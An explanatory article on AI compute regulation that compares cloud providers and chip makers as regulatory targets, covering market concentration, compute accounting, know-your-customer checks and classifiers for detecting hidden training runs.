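# Cloud Providers or Chip Makers: Which Should AI Compute Regulation Target First?

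## What are cloud providers and chip makers, and why regulate AI through them?

AI compute regulation uses law to oversee or restrict artificial intelligence through the computing power it needs. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and most developers rent those chips instead of owning them. Chip makers, such as Nvidia and AMD, design and sell the chips. Cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, run data centres and rent out access to the chips inside. A government that wants to know who is building powerful AI, or to prevent someone from building it, can place legal duties on either. The choice matters because chip makers and cloud providers learn different things about who uses a chip and have different ways to stop that use.

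### Compute and how to measure it

"Compute" means computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a report by nineteen researchers from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI, treats it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Regulators are interested in the compute that comes from AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's are called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from video game hardware. Google designs its own, called TPUs. The report put data-centre AI chips at less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022, according to a summary by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. A rule about AI chips can therefore exclude phones and laptops.

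A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measure the size of a computing job, while FLOP per second measure the speed of a chip, and news reports often confuse the two. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required US companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and about any cluster (a set of linked chips that works as one machine) able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters do not sustain their top speed, so an actual training run would take longer.

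Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. A newer chip with twice the H100's speed counts as two. The H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, so the executive order's threshold for clusters equals about 100,000 H100s. The conversion is convenient but somewhat crude. It leaves out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, both of which affect how well a cluster trains a large model. The result also depends on the number format, since chips work faster on shorter numbers.

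Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, a model learns from data, which concentrates a vast amount of computation in one run. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a user's question. A single answer takes very little compute, and one copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, but with millions of users the total exceeds the compute used for training. Amazon Web Services once estimated that inference made up 90% of its AI workload. The difference matters to regulators because few companies can do the largest training runs, which are hard to hide, while a modest amount of inference could happen almost anywhere.

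### From the designer to the developer

A chip maker like Nvidia designs its chips but relies on a foundry, a factory that prints circuits onto silicon wafers, to manufacture them. The leading foundry is the Taiwanese company TSMC, which depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Other firms cut and package the chips, and still others build them into servers. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists the partners on its new American production line: TSMC for fabrication in Arizona, Amkor and SPIL for packaging, and Foxconn and Wistron for assembling complete systems in Texas.

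Up to this point, the information is mostly about quantities. Nvidia knows what each chip can do and how many it has ordered. TSMC knows whose design it is manufacturing and how many wafers it is making. Neither needs to know who will eventually use the chips.

Chips become harder to track once they are sold. Some cloud providers and AI developers buy from Nvidia directly, but so do distributors, server builders and system integrators, who resell to others. In a footnote in *Segment Information*, part of its filing for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe. This is only a regional estimate. Nvidia may well know more about its largest buyers than it publishes, but it would have little need to estimate if it had a full list of where its chips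 ended up. A server builder knows where it ships the chips next, but that may not be their final destination.

The chip then goes to a data centre for the rest of its working life. The owner may be one of the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), or a smaller specialist such as CoreWeave or Nebius. The owner physically holds the chip and, if it rents capacity out, knows how many chips each account uses and for how many hours, because it bills on that basis.

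The developer comes last. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all build on Nvidia hardware, which Nvidia describes as hosted by cloud providers and used by AI model makers. Developers typically send instructions to the chips over a network, which is known as remote access. Only the developer fully knows what the computation is for, what data goes in and what the finished model can do.

Once a chip is installed, one company usually houses it while another knows best what it is used for, and the chip maker does neither. But one company can fill several of these roles. Google designs TPUs, installs them in its own data centres, rents them to customers and trains its own models on them, which makes it a chip maker, a cloud provider and a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models). Meta buys chips and runs them largely for itself.

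### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, and once it is public, governments cannot withdraw it. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, has finite capacity, so one user's computation displaces another's. The literature also calls compute excludable, meaning that whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, in the last resort by cutting its power or network connection.

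Large amounts of compute are also hard to conceal. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, it would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling and networking, which requires an industrial site and power supply. Inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications, but no comparable measure exists for the quality of an idea or the skill of a researcher.

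The remaining advantage is the small number of suppliers. Uranium enrichment is a useful comparison because governments already police nuclear weapons by controlling their inputs. The Leverhulme Centre notes that each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the compute supply chain have between one and three. Wiblin and Harris interviewed Lennart Heim, a co-author of the Sastry report who was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, for *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (2023). He distinguished people's ability to count and withhold chips, which is a fundamental feature of hardware, from the small number of companies that make them, which could change.

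Compute is still an imperfect way to regulate AI. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given level of ability requires, and some powerful specialised systems never needed much of it. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. They conclude that compute rules suit risks from a small number of very large models. Data centres are also hard to monitor from outside, because most large ones hold general-purpose machines, and a satellite image may show the building but not what runs inside.

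### What a rule might be for

Sastry and colleagues group compute policies by the capacity they give a government, which is useful because different aims call for regulating different companies.

One aim of compute regulation is visibility into who develops and runs advanced AI, and on what scale. Requiring cloud providers to report very large training runs would help, as would an international register of AI chips. A second aim is allocation, which means influencing who gets computing capacity. Export controls deny chips to some countries, while publicly funded computing gives universities more capacity. A third is enforcement, the ability to respond when somebody breaks a rule, for example by withdrawing a developer's access to chips. These aims overlap, since taking compute away from a rule-breaker also changes who gets it. Still, an official mainly worried about a rival country's access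 to hardware will focus on chip sales, while one who wants early warning of a dangerous training run will focus on data centres.

The nineteen researchers did not agree on which of these policies would be desirable. Any of the policies could expose commercial secrets or personal data and concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls the chips.

### Where the question came from

In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most capable AI chips to China. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, a May 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), pointed out that because the rules covered the chips as goods, a Chinese company that could not buy a controlled chip could still rent one through the cloud.

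In an interview published the following month, Wiblin and Harris asked Heim about choke points in chip making. He replied that chips end up in large data centres, and that most AI companies either run such data centres or have a partnership with someone who does, so "cloud is another choke point". One advantage of regulating through the cloud was that a provider can cut off a customer who becomes a concern, while it is much harder to do anything about a chip that has left the country. Heim also guessed that fewer than 100 organisations in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. A regulator who went through the cloud providers would not have to find and persuade each of these organisations.

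Heim still saw a role for chip controls alongside cloud regulation. When Wiblin objected that developers could train their models abroad, Heim proposed exporting chips only to countries that will enforce the same rules. Under this approach, cloud providers would supervise developers day to day, while limits on chip makers' exports would keep developers from escaping that supervision by moving abroad.

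He and Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, turned the idea into a proposal that October. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of customers whose computing passes a high threshold, as banks do before serving a client. They argued that controls on chip exports alone are necessarily blunt. A few chips sent to China would matter little, but a buyer can accumulate them, and after export the seller can neither take them back nor control their use. They nonetheless advised against banning Chinese customers from the American cloud outright, because a ban would cost US providers business and push China towards its own hardware.

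In December, Heim and Egan submitted a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, which had asked the public how it should treat cloud access. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) compares the two routes and rates the cloud as the more precise way to control who uses chips, what for, and for how long. According to a footnote, features built into the chips might one day allow control after the sale. Much of the argument for starting with the cloud depends on such features not yet being ready.

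### What "first target" means

Calling a company the first target of regulation means that it bears the first legal duty, not that it has done wrong. Aviation law requires airlines to check passengers' identities and sometimes to refuse boarding, but this doesn't imply that airlines are to blame for hijackings. Banks must likewise keep records and watch for money laundering. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls private companies in this position "regulatory intermediaries" and notes that there are far fewer cloud providers able to support frontier AI than there are banks. "First" also refers to sequence, since a government that begins with one kind of company can add duties for the other later.

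A government could also regulate AI developers directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Developers are a logical target because they make the decisions that create the risk and know the most about their models, but their compliance is hard to check. Heim and colleagues objected in 2024 that oversight of frontier AI relied on companies' own reports, that companies had growing incentives to obscure the results, and that governments lacked practical tools such as random inspections. SB 53, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the developer normally does the counting. A cloud provider has a separate record of how many chips a customer used and for how long. Multiplying those figures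 by the chips' speed gives an upper limit on the size of any training run the provider hosted, whatever the developer reported. Heim and colleagues therefore propose duties on providers to complement rules for developers, not replace them. If a developer owns its data centre, no outside provider keeps such a record, and the closest independent evidence is the chip maker's sales records.

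## How concentrated are the two markets?

Chip design is more concentrated than chip ownership. According to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases of AI chips, Nvidia designed over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google, the largest owner, held roughly 25% at the end of 2025. A rule on Nvidia alone would therefore cover more compute than a rule on any one cloud provider, which is the main reason to think chip makers are the easier target. But Google and Amazon belong to both markets, Nvidia's lead may be shrinking, and having few firms to regulate is not always an advantage.

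### How researchers estimate the shares

Chip companies do not consistently publish sales figures, so every number in this comparison is an estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, Epoch AI splits the company's reported quarterly revenue among chip models, using what managers tell investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price. It assumes an average price of $25,000 to $32,000 for the H100 and the closely related H200 in 2024, so $10 billion of revenue from those models would mean about 310,000 to 400,000 chips.

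Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's chip shipments can be checked against one good source. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which are about 8% too high and 15% too low, respectively. That is decent accuracy for a calculation from revenue and estimated prices.

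The estimates for the other designers are weaker. Google has kept its TPUs for its own data centres, so they have no sale price. Broadcom turns Google's designs into finished chips and places the orders with TSMC, so the researchers divide Broadcom's revenue from Google by an estimated price per chip. For Huawei they combine outside analysts' figures. They are least sure about Amazon, where they rely on a company disclosure, some analyst coverage and the size of known data centres. Most of their 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two.

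They then convert every chip to H100-equivalents by comparing its top speed on 8-bit numbers. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s, while the H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China under US export rules, counts as about 0.15. In the database's entries for the first quarter of 2024, Nvidia has about 40% of the chips but 62% of the computing capacity. Its share of revenue is higher still. Michael Cembalest, who runs market and investment strategy at J.P. Morgan's asset management arm, puts it at 83% for 2023 to 2025, as Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026) reported. Google and Amazon mostly keep their chips for their own use or rent them out, so they have little chip revenue to count. For a regulator interested in large training runs, capacity is the most useful of these measures.

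Chip ownership also has to be estimated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns TPUs to Google, Trainium chips to Amazon and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company has many customers and often sells through server builders. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements to investors about its biggest customers, then divides the total among them using analysts' counts and the customers' capital spending. The research firm Omdia, for example, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000.

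On this basis, Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A newsletter post from the same project put the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The share is therefore uncertain by at least a few percentage points, and its rise over those two years isn't much larger.

These shares are also a year old. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace held through 2026, about 70% of today's capacity was added after the ownership data end. The companies probably still rank in the same order, but a shift of ten percentage points in either market would not be surprising.

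### The largest designer and the largest owner

| End of 2025 | Chip design | Chip ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Largest company | Nvidia, over 60% | Google, about 25% |
| Five largest together | Nearly 100% | 71% |
| Concentration index | About 4,000 | About 1,200 |

The last row is a rough calculation of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure concentration. It adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Nvidia alone contributes at least 60² = 3,600 to the chip design figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated the capacity of Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents. Roughly 20 million were sold worldwide, so Google's share of chip design was a little under 20%, which adds a few hundred. Among owners, Google contributes 25² = 625.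 The other four hyperscalers share 46 percentage points and would add about 530 if they were equal in size. Their unequal sizes raise the true figure somewhat, but none is larger than Google, so the total cannot come close to 4,000.

The top five designers' share is "nearly 100%" partly because these shares cover only five designers. Meta and Microsoft also make their own chips, but Epoch AI judges that they produce far fewer than Google and Amazon. Including them and small makers such as Cerebras would probably lower the figure by only a few percentage points.

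The 29% missing from the ownership count is a bigger problem. Chinese customers hold just over 5% of world capacity. Roughly another quarter belongs to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, AI developers such as xAI, and many other buyers. There is no complete public list of these other buyers. A government that wanted to reach nearly all AI chips through their owners would first have to identify the owners, whereas there are only a few chip designers to regulate.

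Ownership is also only a rough measure of the cloud market, since Meta and Google use many of their chips themselves. One Epoch researcher's best guess is that Google's AI lab, DeepMind, uses slightly under half of the company's compute. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and re-rents it to its customers. Each provider's share of rented compute would be a better measure for a rule on cloud services, but these datasets do not report it separately, and it could be more or less concentrated than ownership.

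### Companies in both markets

Google is the largest owner of AI chips because it designs so many of its own. About three quarters of its compute comes from its TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, while the other hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia. Amazon falls in between. Epoch's researchers are fairly confident that it shipped more than 2 million of its Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to about 1.35 million H100s. Together, these chips and Google's TPUs make up roughly a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022.

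Google is both the chip maker and the cloud provider for that quarter, so regulating either group would reach the same company. The choice still affects when the duty applies. A rule that takes effect when a chip maker sells a chip to another company would miss a TPU that Google puts in its own data centre. A rule about renting out computing time would cover that TPU if Google rented it to an outside customer, but not if DeepMind used it. In April 2026 Epoch expected Broadcom to begin selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, which would put the TPU on the open market like Nvidia's GPUs.

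Nvidia has only a small cloud business, but it depends heavily on companies with large ones. It told investors that its five largest cloud and hyperscaler customers accounted for a little over 50% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026, and it attributed most of its growth that quarter to other customers. Earlier in 2025, the large cloud providers had made up about half even without Meta, so the top customers' share had started to fall.

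If a government made Nvidia check its buyers, half of the sales checked, by value, would be to five of the best-known companies in the United States, which the government could regulate directly. The checks would be more useful for the other half, since it is spread over many more buyers and was growing faster.

### Is Nvidia's lead shrinking?

Most of the fall in Nvidia's share in Epoch's data, from 100% in early 2022 to below 70% at the end, is an artifact of when the database starts tracking each company. It covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from about the start of 2023, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, so Nvidia is the only company in the data at first.

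The effect of changes in the database's coverage is clearest at the start of 2024. Nvidia's share of newly delivered capacity falls from 84% in the last quarter of 2023 to 62% in the next, but only to 82% if AMD, Amazon and Huawei, which enter the database that January, are left out. A few points of the drop are real because AMD had only just launched its main AI chip, but Amazon and Huawei had been making AI chips for years. Nvidia's share of new capacity stayed between 61% and 62% over the first three quarters of 2024, when the coverage was constant.

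The deals that AI developers have signed for future capacity are better evidence of a decline. In *The Icarus Files*, which J.P. Morgan published on 14 November 2026, Cembalest added up the announced computing agreements of the leading AI developers. Nvidia's share was 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023 to 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*. A revised version lowered the share to 28%. In that version, Exame reports, Nvidia has 12.11 gigawatts of the announced capacity, custom chips developed with Broadcom have 10, AMD has 8, Amazon's Trainium 7, Google's TPUs 6 and Cerebras 0.75.

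The drop from over 80% to 28% compares a share of past revenue with a share of future electrical power, and two chips that draw the same power can differ greatly in speed. The deals cover projects due in 2026 or later, and some may shrink or never happen. OpenAI's agreement with AMD, for instance, is for 6 gigawatts over several generations of chips, with the first gigawatt planned for the second half of 2026. A revision also moved the result by 11 points within a week, which is another reason for caution.

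Still, the direction is believable. Developers have stayed with Nvidia partly because their software depends on its programming platform, CUDA, and moving to another chip took months of engineering. Cembalest says an unnamed leading AI lab used to need six to twelve months to get its models running on AMD's chips and can now do it in three days, with its own AI model doing much of the work. This is a single anecdote, but if other labs have the same experience, Nvidia will lose much of its hold on them.

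If the deals go through as announced, no designer would supply more than 28% of this capacity. The concentration index for these agreements is about 2,060, half the figure for chip design at the end of 2025 but still above the figure for ownership. Five suppliers would account for 98% of the capacity, so regulating chip makers would mean dealing with five companies with similar shares instead of mostly with Nvidia, as it does now.

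The deals also raise the question of who counts as the chip maker. If Broadcom continues to produce Google's TPUs, it will help produce the chips for about 16 of the 44 gigawatts, more than Nvidia. Google determines what a TPU can do, while Broadcom handles the physical design and the manufacturing orders. A law that places duties on "the chip maker" would have to specify which company that is.

### Fewer firms upstream, and less knowledge of use

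The supply chain is most concentrated in the stages before a finished chip leaves the factory. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for making advanced chips, according to analysts' estimates used by Epoch AI. Nearly all high-end AI chips also go through a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS, which joins the processor to its memory. In 2022, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron made 93% of the world's DRAM, the category that includes the fast memory in AI chips, according to Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua's *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). *Smothering Heights* (Cembalest, 2026) describes Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories and ASML's lithography machines as the foundation of the "moat" that protects the industry's leaders.

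A regulator could count chips using quantities that upstream companies know. CoWoS lines could process about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. An inspector at those lines could count almost every high-end AI chip in the world before it was sold. Epoch's researchers work in the other direction, using chip sales to calculate how many wafers TSMC must have used.

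These companies know little about how AI chips are used, mainly because of timing. Epoch assumes that TSMC finishes the processor about ten weeks before the complete chip is sold. The buyer then needs weeks or months to install the chip, which will probably work for three to six years after that. Who rents it and what they train on it are decided long after TSMC finishes its work. ASML is even further removed, since it sells machines to chip factories, which use them to make processors for phones and laptops as well as AI chips.

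Firms further up the supply chain are fewer, but they also know less about how the chips are used. The small number of chip makers is therefore not enough reason to regulate them first, because the same reasoning would favor starting with ASML, a single company that cannot tell a regulator who is training a model. Chip makers may still be a sensible place to start, but the case for them also has to include what they know and what they can do.

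### Does concentration help a regulator?

Supervision is cheaper when there are few firms. A small agency can examine five companies thoroughly, and companies of that size already employ lawyers and compliance staff. Refusing to serve a customer is also more effective in a concentrated market. A developer turned away by one cloud provider can try many others, since about a quarter of capacity is outside both the hyperscalers and China. A chip buyer has very few alternatives if Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all refuse to supply it. New chip suppliers will not appear quickly either. Belfield and Hua put the cost of an advanced chip factory at around $10 billion in 2022 and the construction time at several years.

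But a regulator can become dependent on a company it cannot realistically punish. If Nvidia broke the rules, the obvious severe penalty would be to stop it from selling chips. Both Nvidia and the regulator would know that this would hold up most of the AI industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong.

Nvidia has also invested in the companies it would have to police. According to NDTV Profit, Cembalest calculated that Nvidia spent 58% of its operating cash flow across three quarters on equity investments and acquisitions. He warned that a change in Nvidia's investments and financing could affect cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius. A seller that helps finance its buyers has a reason not to scrutinize them closely. Cloud providers have different conflicts of interest. Google rents compute to Anthropic, which competes with DeepMind, so a duty to investigate large customers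 could give Google an official reason to ask a rival about its plans.

Regulation could also protect the companies that are already large. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, since a company needs roughly the same legal advice and reporting software whether it has ten large customers or a thousand. A compliance programme costing $20 million a year would take 2% of the revenue of a cloud provider with sales of $1 billion, but 0.02% from one with $100 billion. The smaller company would have to raise its prices or accept lower profits, and its customers might move to a hyperscaler.

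The danger of losing small and growing firms is greater in the cloud market, because it has many of them. Chip design has fewer, but technical requirements could keep new ones out. Belfield and Hua considered agreements among chip makers to build security features into AI chips, and thought them compatible with competition law if carefully structured. They warned that a badly structured agreement could exclude new entrants. For example, an established company might help write a standard around technology it already owns.

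Heim and his co-authors reply that the duties they propose for cloud providers should have little effect on competition, because only very large workloads would trigger them. A provider that rents out a few hundred chips at a time would have nothing to report. This answers most of the worry about small companies, at least when the rule takes effect, but it is less convincing for a medium-sized provider that wants to host its first frontier developer. That provider would have to set up the whole compliance programme to win a single contract, while competing with hyperscalers that had already spread the cost over several.

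The reply also depends on keeping the threshold up to date. Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold for clusters was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, or 0.5% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. If capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a cluster of that size will be less than 0.05% of the total two years later, and a fixed threshold will catch many companies that are not large. Raising the threshold every year would keep them out, but officials would have to decide whether a cluster dangerous enough to report one year was safe the next, even though its chips were the same and better algorithms let developers do more with them.

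## What can a cloud provider see, and what can it stop?

A cloud provider deals with its customer for as long as the customer uses the chips, so it can learn a lot about the work without reading the customer's files, and it can end the rental. But it normally doesn't learn what data a model is training on or whether anyone has tested the model for dangerous abilities, and many customers would object if it tried to find out.

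### What the provider's own records contain

Suppose a developer rents 16,000 H100s for 90 days to train a language model. To open an account, the developer gives the provider a legal name, an address, bank details and a tax number. The provider's systems log when the developer's staff connect, and from which devices and network addresses. The provider's billing records show the type and number of chips and the hours of use.

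Data centre engineers also monitor power consumption and the traffic between servers, and some track how busy each chip is and how fast it reads from its memory. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that they often used such readings to understand customers' jobs and improve the service. Most of what a regulator might ask for therefore already exists, though not necessarily in one place or in a standard format.

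Some of these records are more reliable than others. A customer can give a false name or connect through an intermediary, but it can hardly falsify the number of chips it rents, because the provider assigns them. It can change its power use and network traffic by running the job differently, but this usually slows the job.

How much a provider can see inside a server also depends on the type of rental. Often the provider runs its own software, called a hypervisor, underneath the customer's, and can take readings from there. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer controls all the software on the machine. The provider still runs the network and can meter the electricity, but any reading from inside the chip passes through software the customer could alter.

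Providers do not normally look at a training run's code, data or settings. According to Heim and colleagues, they open customer data only with permission, when the health of the cluster requires it, or when the law compels them.

### Estimating the size of a training run

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer has used. The basic formula is:

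operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, about 9.9 × 10^14 for an H100 working on 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the job achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. If the developer's 16,000 chips run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds, the result is:

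16,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 4.9 × 10^25 operations

That is about half of the 10^26 at which California's SB 53 applies.

The provider knows everything in this formula except utilisation, which it has to measure or assume. The same rental produces 3.7 × 10^25 operations at 30% utilisation and 1.2 × 10^26 at 100%, which no real run reaches. So a provider with only its billing records could say that the developer might have crossed the 10^26 threshold, but not that it had.

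The number format adds more uncertainty. An H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that trained partly in 8-bit could reach a much higher count with the same chips in the same time. Estimates also depend on the assumed peak speed. Heim and colleagues write that reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation, but with the peak speed used here, the formula gives about 38,000. A rule that relied on compute accounting would have to standardise these conventions, or two honest providers could report very different figures for the same job.

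Providers can narrow the range by measuring chip activity. Counters on each chip record how many instructions it has executed, and the rate at which data moves in and out of memory also indicates how hard the chip is working. Power is a rougher guide because a chip's electricity use does not rise in proportion to its output.

Even an exact count of a customer's computing use covers everything the customer ran, which could be one large model, ten small ones, or a month of failed experiments. The total is therefore an upper limit for any single model. Traffic between servers helps distinguish these cases, since 16,000 chips that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same job, while sixteen groups of 1,000 that never communicate are not.

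If the developer in this example declared a run of 5 × 10^24 operations, the provider's figure would be ten times higher. A regulator would then know to ask the developer about the difference, which might have a good explanation.

### Telling training from inference

A provider can also infer what type of job a customer is running, which the literature calls workload classification. Large training runs are recognisable because they keep thousands of chips steadily busy, the chips exchange data in regular patterns, and little traffic goes to or from the internet. A system answering users' questions constantly exchanges traffic with those users.

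By 2022, researchers had trained a classifier to recognise such patterns, and it could identify AI jobs with 95% accuracy in data from a computing cluster at MIT. Heim and colleagues thought this was not good enough for regulation, because the researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, in more controlled conditions than a commercial data centre, and a 5% error rate could mean reporting many innocent customers.

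More recent results are better. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other jobs on nine Nvidia GPU models. Once a second, they took nine readings available on every recent Nvidia chip, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals code or data. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other jobs.

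The share of alarms that are false depends on how common training is. If a provider screened 1,000 jobs, 100 of them training, the classifier would find 99 of the 100 but also flag about 28 of the other 900, so more than a fifth of its alarms would be wrong. That error rate would be tolerable if an alarm led to a phone call, but much less so if it led to an automatic report to the government or a suspended account. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier produces a probability, so its user can choose the cut-off. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a provider worried about annoying its customers.

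In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 and recorded its current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. From these recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models it had not seen before. Because the probe is outside the machine, nobody can fake the reading by altering the machine's software. This matters for bare-metal rentals, and even more where a regulator distrusts the operator. However, somebody has to install and guard the probes.

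Both teams also disguised training as other work. Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy on the hardest disguises was 43% to 87%, and Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. A customer could therefore sometimes hide a run, but would have to rent substantially more chips or wait longer for the same result.

Both experiments were far smaller than a frontier training run. Rahman and Tajdari tested servers with up to eight chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip. A provider observing 16,000 chips has much more evidence, including the network traffic, so classification may well be easier at that scale, but these results don't establish that.

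The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to separate. This is already happening in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing the answers is inference, but its purpose is training. A regulator overseeing training would have to decide how to count such a run before a provider could classify it.

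### Four roles for providers

Laws could make use of this knowledge in several ways. Heim and colleagues propose that providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

As a securer, a provider protects the models in its data centres from theft. Theft matters for oversight because a thief who copies a finished model does not need to rent thousands of chips to train one, and so avoids every check on large training runs. Providers already use locks, guards and firewalls, and keep customers' systems separate. Heim and colleagues judge that these measures are enough against most opportunistic criminals if the customer is careful too, but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

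A record keeper stores information about customers and their use of chips for officials to consult later. If a model caused serious harm, for example, investigators could find out who had rented the chips used to build it. This is the easiest role because providers already keep most of the records.

A verifier checks whether customers are who they claim to be and whether their chip use matches what they have declared. The provider in the earlier example would act as a verifier if it compared its estimate of 4.9 × 10^25 operations with the developer's declaration and asked about the difference.

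An enforcer refuses, limits or ends a customer's access. Heim and colleagues want to keep this role separate from verification, because a government may want to stop a customer for reasons the provider doesn't know, such as secret intelligence. Likewise, a provider that discovers a violation may only need to report it and leave the penalty to the authorities.

The proposal would make cloud providers responsible for supervising their own customers. Losing a large customer costs a provider a lot of money, and some providers have also invested in the developers they host. To address this conflict of interest, Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for providers. Where a developer owns its data centre, they suggest regulators may have to inspect it directly.

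### How a know-your-customer scheme would work

Egan and Heim modelled the know-your-customer scheme they proposed in 2023 on banking, and the US Commerce Department proposed one for foreign customers in January 2024. Such a scheme needs a threshold, because checking every student who rents a GPU for an afternoon would be expensive and pointless. At 40% utilisation, a customer needs about 32,500 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a rule might apply to anyone who rents that many. But a developer with 16,000 chips could reach about the same total by renting them for six months. The threshold therefore has to be low enough to catch customers who could eventually reach the reporting line, or the provider has to keep a running total of each customer's use and begin its checks when the total gets close.

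Interconnected, a technology blog, objected in 2023 that the amount of compute was the wrong trigger for stopping foreign adversaries, because an American regulator would want to know about a terrorist group or blacklisted company that rented even a few chips. It suggested that providers continuously check their customers against the government's lists of sanctioned organisations. A provider can combine these checks with a compute threshold by screening every customer automatically and saving the expensive investigation for the few that rent thousands of chips.

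That investigation is the identity check, in which the provider asks for company registration documents and finds out who ultimately owns or controls the customer (the "beneficial owner"). Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks' "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report. This would be far too expensive for ordinary customers but is reasonable for a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. Shell companies remain a problem, as do resellers who rent capacity from a large provider and pass it on. Heim and colleagues also expect AI-generated identity documents to make fraud easier.

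The developer then declares how it intends to use the chips, and the provider logs the number of chips and hours. The provider's software classifier checks whether the pattern of use fits the declaration. If the developer declared inference but the classifier indicates training, a staff member investigates.

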